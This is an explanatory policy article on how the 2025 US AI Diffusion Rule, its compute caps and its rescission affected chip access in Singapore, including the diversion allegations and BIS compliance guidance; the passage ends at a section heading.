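# Singapore under the US AI Diffusion Rule and after its 2025 rescission

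## US chip export controls and why Singapore was in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on exports of the advanced computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The outgoing Biden administration published it on January 15, 2025, as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rule divided all countries into three groups. Singapore was in the middle group with about 150 others, so the rule capped the chips its buyers could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it.

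### What buyers in Singapore could do before 2025

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular controlled item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export control rules and decides on applications. Most goods don't need a license. Whether an item does depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. Applicants can normally expect a license under a "presumption of approval" and a refusal under a "presumption of denial".

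The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A distributor in Singapore who resells a controlled chip to a buyer in Malaysia therefore has to check the US rules, just as the original seller did.

US export controls can also cover chips made outside the United States. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is a Californian company that relies on factories in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule covers items made abroad with certain American technology, software or tools if they are going to a destination or buyer that the rule specifies. Many advanced chips are made with such technology, software or tools, so in practice whether the rule covers them depends mostly on where they are going.

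In October 2022 BIS used these powers to require a license for sending advanced chips, and some of the machinery that makes them, to China. It wanted to slow China's military modernization and its use of AI for surveillance. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip requirement from China and Macau to the countries in three of its standing lists: Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). BIS exempted any country that was also in group A:5 or A:6, which hold allies and other favored partners. It worried that chips sold to the newly covered countries would be sent on to China. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a law firm's guide for exporters, gives the example of the United Arab Emirates,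 which was in D:4 and had no exemption.

As of November 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, listed Singapore in A:6 and not in any part of Group D. Either fact alone would have kept Singapore outside the 2023 requirement.

Nvidia's H100 was the most important chip in these arguments. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 that alone puts a chip in the strictest category. A Singapore-owned company could still buy any number of H100s for its own use in Singapore without a US license.

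From 2023, sellers needed a license to export the chips anywhere in the world if they knew that the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, including China. Applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up cloud or data servers in other countries and training their models there. Sales to a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a license that would probably be denied, while sales to a Singaporean firm needed none. The rule relied heavily on sellers knowing who owned their customers and what those customers would do with the chips, which buyers who meant to pass them on to China had a strong reason to hide.

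### The three tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license by default for advanced chips going to any country. It also replaced the list of country groups in the foreign direct product rule with the word "worldwide". Earlier controls had covered even small numbers of chips going to countries of concern. BIS now wanted to oversee large quantities going to all other countries, because clusters of that size could train the most advanced models. It also cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in "a range of uncontrolled destinations". Singapore was uncontrolled in this sense, although BIS did not name it in that passage.

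The rule was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect while the agency was still accepting comments. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

BIS then made exceptions to the worldwide requirement, creating what became known as the three tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were European (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there needed no license, but they had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission. The White House's public statement that "no restrictions" applied to sales to these partners was therefore slightly overstated. The Tier 1 exception depended on where a company was headquartered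 as well as where the chips went, so a Singaporean company could not have used it for a data center in Tokyo.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged. The remaining countries were in Tier 2. Buyers there could place small orders after the seller had notified BIS, and could get licenses for larger ones until their country reached its cap for 2025 to 2027. Companies that BIS had vetted could obtain more.

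BIS gave two criteria for placing a country in Tier 1. The government had to have measures in place to prevent diversion, which means the movement of a controlled chip to a user or country that US rules bar from having it. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Unlike the first criterion, which concerns laws and enforcement, the second is close to a judgment about whether a country's companies are aligned with the United States and its allies.

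BIS published no reason for leaving Singapore out of Tier 1, no scores or thresholds for the two criteria, and no country-by-country assessment. Its older lists don't explain the decision either. BIS put Taiwan in Tier 1 even though, like Singapore, it was in A:6 and participated in none of the four multilateral export control regimes that the table tracks. It left out Switzerland and Poland, which participated in all four.

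Jamus Lim, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked the government what improvements the United States had named as conditions for a higher status. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, answered on February 18, 2025, that the United States had not communicated any (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). When pressed again that day, Tan said Washington had not shared its requirements for the tiers either.

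Any explanation is therefore an inference. Diversion is the obvious candidate because it was one of the two criteria, and American politicians soon accused Singapore of tolerating it. But the best-known accusations came after the rule, and the drafters may or may not have shared the suspicions behind them.

### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

Two weeks after the rule appeared, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Republican chairman John Moolenaar and senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz. They wanted stronger controls on shipments through third countries with a high risk of diversion, and gave Singapore as their example. Singapore, they noted, accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, although most of the shipments went to users elsewhere. They argued that countries like Singapore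 should face strict licensing requirements unless they proved willing to crack down on Chinese transshipment through their territory.

The 22% is accurate, but it measures something other than shipments. In its filing for the quarter that ended on October 27, 2024, Nvidia sorted revenue by the customer's billing location:

| Billing location | Quarter, $ million | Share | Nine months, $ million | Share |
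|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,800 | 42% | 41,318 | 45% |
| Singapore | 7,697 | 22% | 17,356 | 19% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 5,416 | 15% | 11,574 | 13% |
| Taiwan | 5,153 | 15% | 15,266 | 17% |
| Other countries | 2,016 | 6% | 5,652 | 6% |
| Total | 35,082 | | 91,166 | |

Nvidia added that most shipments associated with the Singapore revenue went to other places, and that shipments to Singapore itself were "insignificant".

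Lim mixed up the same figures in Singapore's parliament. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) records Lim citing $91 billion in total revenue over nine months, with about $7 billion from Singapore and $12 billion from China, and concluding that Singapore made up around 20%. The $7 billion covers only one quarter, while the other two figures cover nine months. Seven out of 91 would be 8%. Singapore's correct nine-month figure is $17.4 billion, or 19%, so Lim's conclusion was about right. That figure also puts Singapore well ahead of China and second only to the United States.

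In the same quarter of 2023, Singapore accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue, or $2.7 billion. Over the next year, Nvidia's billings there nearly tripled, while its total sales almost doubled.

Tan answered that global companies commonly centralize billing in a hub without needing to ship the goods there. According to the government's checks, less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from products physically shipped into Singapore, mainly for large enterprises and the government. One percent of that quarter's revenue is about $350 million, less than a twentieth of what Nvidia billed to Singapore. Nvidia's filing supports Tan's general point but gives no comparable percentage.

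This is a good answer to the charge of transshipment through Singapore's territory. It is a weaker answer to the broader worry about diversion, because a company registered in Singapore can buy chips, take delivery in a third country and send them on to China. Assessing that risk requires knowing who the customers were. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later gave partial information in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), saying that more than 99% of the data center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. Her figure covers a quarter in mid-2025, so it does not settle what happened in 2024. Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to Singapore in that quarter, as Fortune (2025) reported, and even a fraction of one percent of that would buy a fair number of chips.

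### The DeepSeek allegation

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that performed well enough to make some observers doubt that the US controls were working. Reports emerged at the end of the month that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore (The Star, *Nvidia-Deepseek*, 2025).

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry replied the next day in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025). It repeated Nvidia's explanation that many customers use their Singapore entities to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western countries, and Nvidia's statement that there was "no reason to believe" DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from Singapore. The ministry said it expected American companies to comply with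 US export controls and Singaporean law, and that Singapore's customs and law enforcement agencies would keep working with their US counterparts.

On the central question, the ministry relied on the seller's word. It reported no findings of its own about DeepSeek, and two and a half weeks later Tan told parliament that the government was still scrutinizing the matter.

The American side had not proved its case either. The House committee's April 2025 report put DeepSeek's stock of Nvidia processors at 60,000 or more, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, and found that the company may have got around the controls to acquire them. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, singling out Malaysia and Singapore. A large stock does not by itself show smuggling. The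 two lawmakers had said in their January letter that DeepSeek made extensive use of the H800, which Nvidia designed to fall outside the controls, and the H20, which was still outside them at the time.

### What Singapore's own law covers

Singapore controls sensitive exports through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002, which Singapore Customs enforces. The list of controlled goods follows four multilateral regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use technology, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Exporting, transshipping or brokering listed goods without a permit is a crime, as is giving false information about them.

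The US chip controls belong to none of these regimes. Ministers called them unilateral and said Singapore currently had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, argued that some 200 countries could each issue their own export rules, and Singapore could not be bound to enforce them all. He also presented the policy as even-handed, one the government could state in the same words in Beijing and Washington.

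The Singapore government still expected companies to take foreign controls into account where these applied to their business, and it offered to help foreign investigators as far as its own law allowed. Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore would not let companies use its good reputation to evade controls that applied to them, and that it would act on "evasion, deception, false declarations or even mis-accounting".

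A trader who reexports H100s from Singapore to China and declares the shipment honestly breaks US law but, on the ministers' account of the US controls, would not break Singaporean law for that reason alone. If the trader lies to the supplier about where the chips are going, the lie can be an offense in Singapore regardless of US rules. Most smugglers presumably have to lie to somebody, so the gap between the two countries' laws may be smaller in practice.

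A case that became public eight days after the debate shows what kind of charge is available. On February 26, 2025, police carried out a series of raids and arrested three men. Prosecutors charged them the next day with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Singapore's home affairs minister says that the investigation started from an anonymous tip-off, with no request from a foreign government, and dismisses speculation linking it to the circumvention of US chip controls.

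In April the government followed with a joint advisory to businesses. According to WorldECR (2025), officials encouraged companies to check their customers and end users and to watch for red flags such as abnormal shipping routes. The advisory did not change the law. If "measures to prevent diversion" meant a legal duty to enforce US chip controls, Singapore would have fallen short in both January and April 2025, but BIS never said that it defined the phrase this way.

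## The compute caps and Singapore's response

The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power buyers in Singapore could import, and the limits varied widely by buyer. They would hardly have affected a small research lab. A Singaporean cloud company would have had to share a national allocation with other buyers or go through a demanding approval process. A large American rival, once approved, could have imported more chips than the whole allocation.

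### From TPP to numbers of chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed times bit length that it also used to classify chips. Nvidia's H100 is advertised at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824.

Choosing a different bit length changes the result little, because the H100 works about twice as fast on numbers half as long. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the 8-bit speed and gets 15,831. It also describes the advertised speeds as exaggerated, since an H100 falls more than 25% short of them on repeated matrix multiplication, the arithmetic AI models mostly use.

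BIS allocated each Tier 2 country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is equivalent to 49,924 H100s, which most people rounded to 50,000. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas (2025) puts their cost at roughly $1.25 billion. For comparison, Harithas says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older and weaker chip.

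Newer chips would have used up the allocation faster. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the allocation would have covered about 21,900 of them. Patel and colleagues calculate that it would have covered only 13,166 of the newer GB300s.

A country's cap would have allowed 49,900 H100s or 21,900 B200s, which have the same total TPP. Harithas presents the cap as shrinking over time, but only the number of chips would have fallen. The largest clusters elsewhere kept growing while the allocation stayed fixed, so the country's computing power would have fallen relative to theirs.

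The allocation covered chips in place, so a chip stopped counting once it failed or its owner resold it or moved it elsewhere. Chips shipped before 2025 never counted. BIS started the count in January 2025, four months before companies had to comply with the rule, and Patel and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would report the shipments made in between.

### The routes to chips

A buyer in Singapore could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, equivalent to just under 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

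Small orders did not count against the national allocation of 790 million TPP, so Singapore's total imports could exceed it. Ten buyers taking their full small-order allowance for three years would together have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the allocation. Patel and colleagues call this exception a loophole because many smugglers may already deal in small quantities and could spread their orders among shell companies.

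Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its allocation, then apply a policy of denial. Each application had to include a purchase order or equivalent contract, and licenses would generally last one year, which would have made it hard to reserve chips for a data center years from completion. Access was first come, first served, and Patel and colleagues estimate that one cloud company building a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200s could have taken a country's entire allocation.

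BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. The rule included a list for such countries, but the list was empty when the rule was published. BIS did not spell out what a government had to promise. It is unclear whether Singapore could have satisfied Washington without taking on a legal duty to enforce US chip controls.

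A company that wanted far more chips could ask BIS to validate it as a **national validated end user (NVEU)** for one country, which would give it its own limit, separate from the national allocation. The limit was 633 million TPP, or 40,000 H100s, for the first quarter of 2025. It was to overtake the national allocation in the second quarter and reach 5.064 billion TPP, or 320,000 H100s, in 2027. Several companies could hold NVEU status in the same country, each with a separate limit.

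NVEUs faced strict conditions. Their data centers had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services. Each company had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. It also had to report its inventory and customers twice a year, and explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

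The rule's guidelines also made companies eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. Under another passage, however, Washington might seek assurances before approving an application, and Harithas describes these assurances as "strongly encouraged". On the stricter reading, no Singaporean company could have qualified until the two governments had reached an arrangement.

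**Universal validated end users (UVEUs).** Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. A UVEU could place up to 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, with no more than 7% in any one non-Tier 1 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS said it would decide on complete UVEU applications within 30 days, but its NVEU provisions set no deadline.

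The table converts each limit into chips, using 15,824 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s | B200s | Counts against the national allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 747 | No |
| Licenses, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,924 | 21,944 | Yes |
| Licenses, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,848 | 43,888 | Yes |
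| NVEU, per company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,002 | 17,583 | No |
| NVEU, per company, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,020 | 140,666 | No |
| UVEU, per company | 7% of its own computing power | varies | varies | No |

Another exception mattered to Singapore because it is a logistics hub. Private companies could receive chips without using the national allocation if the chips were for manufacturing, or for storage before being shipped to permitted customers. The companies had to keep records of what entered and left each facility.

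### Which buyers the cap would have bound

An American cloud company with UVEU status that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 7% of them, or 70,000, in Singapore. That is 40% more than the national allocation, and none of these chips would have counted against it. Three such companies could have placed 210,000 there, and their limits would have risen whenever they bought more chips for use anywhere in the world.

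A UVEU would have needed about 713,000 H100s in total for its 7% share to match Singapore's allocation, so a smaller Tier 1 company could have placed far fewer chips in Singapore.

An order of 10,000 H100s from a Singaporean cloud company would have been about six times the limit for the small-order exception. Without NVEU status, the company would have needed a license, and five such orders would have used up Singapore's entire allocation through the end of 2027.

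The cap would therefore mainly have limited buyers that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year and lacked BIS validation. These might have included local cloud companies, a national computing project or a group of universities. The rule is ambiguous about whether the cap applied to American companies without UVEU status. BIS's explanation ties the allocation to buyers headquartered in Tier 2, while the regulation also mentions shipments into a Tier 2 country.

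A Singaporean company that could not buy enough chips could still have rented them from an American company, but the rule limited their use for training. Validated companies would have needed permission from BIS to train the most advanced closed models for customers headquartered outside Tier 1, or to train them for anyone in a data center outside Tier 1. An American company with 70,000 chips in Singapore could have used them to run its best model for customers, but would have needed permission to train the next one there.

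BIS also required a license to export the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. License applications faced a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside Tier 1. BIS exempted models with public weights, and closed models no more capable than the best of those. American companies could keep controlled weights in their own Singapore data centers if they met the security conditions. The rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet.

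### What Singapore's government and companies said

Tan See Leng set out the Ministry of Trade and Industry's policy in Singapore's parliament on February 18, 2025. He said the objective was adequate access to AI computing for both local and international companies operating in Singapore. The government would ensure that American cloud companies could continue to operate there as Universal Validated End Users (UVEUs), and would support local companies that applied to become National Validated End Users (NVEUs).

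In the exchange that followed, which Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry also published, Tan said that neither group's chips would count against the national cap. Tan added that most of the industry's demand for advanced chips in Singapore came from US-headquartered cloud companies: "Meta, Amazon, Google and so on".

If so, the cap would not have affected most of Singapore's supply, provided BIS approved those companies. But Tan gave no figures, and demand in early 2025 is a poor guide to what local companies might have wanted by 2027. Buyers who expect a shortage may also drop projects that would otherwise have added to demand.

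Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told parliament that Singapore was in Tier 2 "in good company with about 150 other countries". Tan used the same phrase. Tier 2 included Switzerland and Israel but also Yemen, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were in Tier 1.

Balakrishnan declined to discuss the exact number of chips, or whether it "currently poses a constraint for us", saying that Singapore should not compromise its negotiating position. His caution was reasonable, because calling the cap harmless would have given Washington less reason to raise it, while calling it a serious constraint might have led investors to look elsewhere. As a result, the public record contains no official estimate of how tight the cap would have been.

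The ministers were also vague about Tier 1. Jamus Lim had asked whether reclassification was a specific goal of foreign policy, and neither minister said that it was. Mark Lee, a nominated member, asked what Tier 2 status would mean for investment and for Singapore's ambition to be a center of AI development. Tan replied that the national AI strategy also relied on talent and infrastructure, but did not estimate the effect. He was more definite about chip manufacturing, saying that the US controls had little effect on Singapore's factories because they mostly make older types of chip for appliances, cars and industrial equipment.

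Tan said the ministry was consulting companies in Singapore about the rule's possible effects, but did not tell parliament what the companies had said. American companies openly criticised the rule. In *What Will Trump 2.0 Do?*, a commentary for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), Adrian Ang (2025) reports that Nvidia accused the US government of "sweeping overreach". Oracle, an American cloud company, called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the US technology industry".

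Both companies had sales at stake. Harithas notes that Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have pushed it above the 7% limit there. Patel and colleagues thought the rule suited Oracle's larger competitors and called it regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### The argument over staying a generation behind

Ang objected that the rule made Washington the "gatekeeper" of global AI development. He argued that it would leave Southeast Asian countries at a disadvantage in developing or deploying the most advanced models, with consequences for their economies and their hopes of becoming a digital hub. His point about development is hard to dispute, since the restrictions on training were meant to have that effect. The argument is weaker for deployment, because companies in Singapore could still have used the most advanced American models over the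 internet. To host the closed models themselves, however, they would have needed a license that BIS would probably have refused.

Ang saw some promise in open models such as DeepSeek's, which countries could adapt to their own languages and needs at lower cost. But he advised governments in the region to be careful in the short term, because Washington might see adopting these models as an attempt to leave the American technology system.

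Harithas agreed that the US government meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind, and thought they would resent it. He thought the main danger for the United States was that countries might gradually move away from American technology, either by building less powerful systems of their own or by relying on open models from China. He did not expect this to happen quickly, since China's chips were well behind Nvidia's and its factories could not make enough of them.

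He also expected the rule to tie Tier 2 countries to American cloud companies. Data center owners often borrow heavily to build. An owner waiting for NVEU approval would have had loan payments due and no chips to earn money with, and would probably have leased the building to a company that already had UVEU status. Supporting American UVEUs, as Tan planned, would have brought plenty of computing power to Singapore, but American companies would have owned it and decided who could rent it.

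BIS had an answer to the complaint about falling behind. It said it had based the NVEU limits on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and on how fast those clusters were likely to grow. The limits corresponded to clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it believed the most advanced models would need. It said that spreading the technology in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

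Very few companies intend to train a frontier model, and for the rest a lag of 12 months is a modest handicap. The NVEU limit, measured in computing power, also grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, contrary to Harithas's claim that it would "shrink dramatically" as chips improved. The larger uncertainty is whether BIS forecast the growth of frontier clusters correctly. If they grew faster than it expected, the lag would have been longer than 12 months.

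This defense does not apply to the national allocation. BIS said the allocation would limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validation, so it was partly meant to be inconvenient. BIS did not explain how it arrived at 790 million TPP. On the NVEU schedule, that amount was about a year behind the frontier in spring 2025. By early 2027 it would have been almost three years behind, even if a single buyer had held all of it.

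BIS also did not explain why every country should get the same amount. Singapore did rather well under this rule, since its allocation was as large as that of India, which has more than 200 times as many people. Harithas ranked Malaysia and India as the countries that would be hit hardest. He expected Malaysia's data center capacity to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Singapore, by contrast, is short of electricity and had stopped approving new data centers in 2019, though in 2024 it pledged to add 300 megawatts. Harithas did not convert those megawatts into chips, so his figures do not show whether Singapore would have reached the cap or run short of power first.

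Harithas proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries that had large investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. They would receive bigger allocations and faster NVEU approvals. He thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule, but the administration dropped it three months later.

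## The May 2025 rescission and the guidance on diversion

On May 13, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. The rule's text, however, stayed in the regulations until November 2026. During those 18 months, a Singapore-owned company could buy chips for its own use without a cap, but its suppliers came under more pressure to find out who would use the chips and where.

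### The announcement and the formal repeal

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The press release included no estimate of the burden or the lost innovation. The complaint about second-tier status plainly covered Singapore.

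BIS announced the rescission in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. It said it planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and promised to issue a replacement rule later. In the meantime, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. He also promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name them.

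BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that also imposed a new license requirement on Singapore. BIS noted there that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Until the repeal, the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

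Companies could reasonably rely on Kessler's order, but it gave them less security than a repeal because BIS could have withdrawn it at any time. The law firm Miller Chevalier advised that the controls would return to what they had been in December 2024. BIS seems to have agreed. In guidance issued on the day of the announcement, it told sellers to warn customers about the license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the old exemption for A:5 and A:6. Those were the 2023 rules, under which exports to Singapore needed no license.

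*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a lack of clarity about provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. BIS eventually removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the exception for chips used in manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule.

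### What changed for buyers in Singapore

After the rescission, the national allocation of about 50,000 H100s and the certificates for small orders no longer applied. Singaporean companies did not need to become national validated end users, so the trade ministry's plan to support their applications lapsed. American cloud companies could build data centers in Singapore without universal validated end user status, and they no longer had to keep less than 7% of their computing power there. They also no longer needed permission to train their most advanced models in Singapore.

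The older controls stayed, including the license requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary gained nothing from the rescission. Anyone reexporting the chips from Singapore to China also still needed a license.

### Chips that train models for Chinese customers

BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the announcement. The policy statement (BIS 2025) addressed a gap in the ownership rules. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s for a data center in Singapore could still rent them there from someone else. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014.

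The policy statement left that position in place but warned that the catch-all controls might apply. These require a license, whatever the item's usual treatment, when someone knows that it will serve certain dangerous purposes. The relevant ones here were weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS listed three activities that might need a license:

- selling chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country
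- putting chips that a provider already has to that use, which BIS treats as a transfer within the country
- supporting such training in any way as a "U.S. person"

The second item could apply to a Singapore cloud company that lawfully bought its H100s in 2024 and took on a Chinese customer in 2025, even though no chip had moved. An American who helped with the training could need a license under the third item.

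On its face, the statement required a license for training on behalf of Chinese companies only if the company providing the computing power knew that the resulting model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A model that recommends clothes to shoppers would not normally qualify. A general-purpose language model is much harder to judge, since a military could use it for many things. BIS said that access to advanced chips for training had "the potential" to enable military uses, but it did not explain how a cloud company should decide whether a particular customer's model would be used that way. The press release also warned about chips used for inference, which means running a model after training, but the policy statement covered only training.

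BIS also warned that it could place foreign companies on the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if no one had broken the rules. Parties on the list need a license to receive American goods. BIS gave the example of training AI models that could support Chinese weapons or military intelligence. The law firm Crowell compares this to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for dealings outside American jurisdiction. For a Singapore data center that depends on Nvidia, losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine.

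### The warning about Huawei's chips

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) made it risky for Singaporean companies frustrated by the US rules to use Chinese chips instead. General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, selling, storing, financing, servicing or using an item if they know that someone has violated the export regulations in connection with it, or is about to. BIS listed three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as presumptively covered.

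BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips were probably designed with American software, made on equipment derived from American technology, or both. The designer would have needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send the chips back. BIS thought a violation was likely unless they had obtained those licenses. It told anyone planning to use such a chip to confirm with the supplier that the designer and the factory had the licenses they needed. Companies could still test individual chips to find out what they could do.

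BIS addressed the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad", so it covered a data center in Singapore even if its chips had never entered the United States. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS later removed some of the language about Huawei from its press release but kept the guidance. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to ban Chinese chips worldwide on a mere presumption. A Singaporean company with business in both countries could now face American penalties for using Ascend chips or legal trouble in China for refusing them because of the guidance.

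### How guidance gives exporters "knowledge"

None of the three documents was a regulation, and none created a new license requirement. They had legal force because many existing requirements depend on a person's "knowledge". Under the export regulations, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard emphasizes in its analysis of the guidance. BIS also forbids what it calls self-blinding, or avoiding the facts in order to avoid needing a license.

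Before May 2025, a company using Ascend chips could have said that it did not know how Huawei made them. BIS then announced that there was "a high probability" that their design and production had required a license, which is almost the exact wording of the legal test for knowledge. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as giving BIS's own knowledge to industry.

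The red flags work less directly, because they are facts for the seller to look for in customers BIS has never seen. If a seller notices one, asks no questions and ships anyway, prosecutors can use the published list to argue that it ignored an obvious warning. The seller could still dispute what it knew about that sale, and a general warning does not prove that any given customer is a smuggler. But many companies would rather lose a sale than risk a legal dispute with the US government.

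### An invented order from a Singapore reseller

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags and seven steps for checking new customers. It recommends these steps especially for customers outside group A:1, the Wassenaar Arrangement column in the US export rules' country table. Singapore is not in that group, so its companies could still expect more questions than French or Japanese buyers, even though the Diffusion Rule's cap was gone.

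Suppose a company formed in Singapore in March 2024 asks an American manufacturer for 200 servers, each holding eight H100s, for a data center in Malaysia. In mid-2025 neither country required a license for an ordinary buyer. The manufacturer looks into the order and finds the following:

| What the manufacturer finds | Why it is a red flag | What BIS suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller did not exist before 2024 | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Check its date of incorporation and its owners |
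| Its website is a single page | The company has little or no online presence | Check whether its line of business fits the order |
| The order names a freight company in Malaysia as the final recipient | Such a company would not normally need many AI servers | Get the address where the servers will be installed |
| The named end user's address is a virtual office | The end user has no distinct premises of its own | Get an end-user certificate naming everyone involved |
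| The data center won't confirm its power supply or cooling | It may be unable to run the servers | Get a written statement, and visit or send an auditor |
| The data center rents out computing power but won't discuss its users | Some of them may be headquartered in China | Get a statement that it does not train models for companies based in China |

Having no record of purchases before October 2022 is weak evidence of diversion, because that is true of every company founded since. Another red flag covers customers that did buy before then but have bought far more since. Nvidia's sales almost doubled in the year to October 2024 alone, so these two red flags must cover many honest customers. The freight company and the silent data center are more worrying, particularly together.

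BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can supply 10 megawatts or more to such servers. The 200 servers in this order would need only about 2 megawatts, at around 10 kilowatts each, so a data center below that threshold could take all of them.

A red flag does not prohibit the sale. If the reseller names a real end user with no Chinese parent, and an auditor confirms that the data center is ready for the servers, the manufacturer can ship without a license. BIS says a reseller's refusal to sign anything may itself be a red flag. A reseller that readily signs a false certificate is harder to detect, because checking the documents may not expose it and even a site visit shows only what is there that day.

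### Singapore's advisory and the server fraud case

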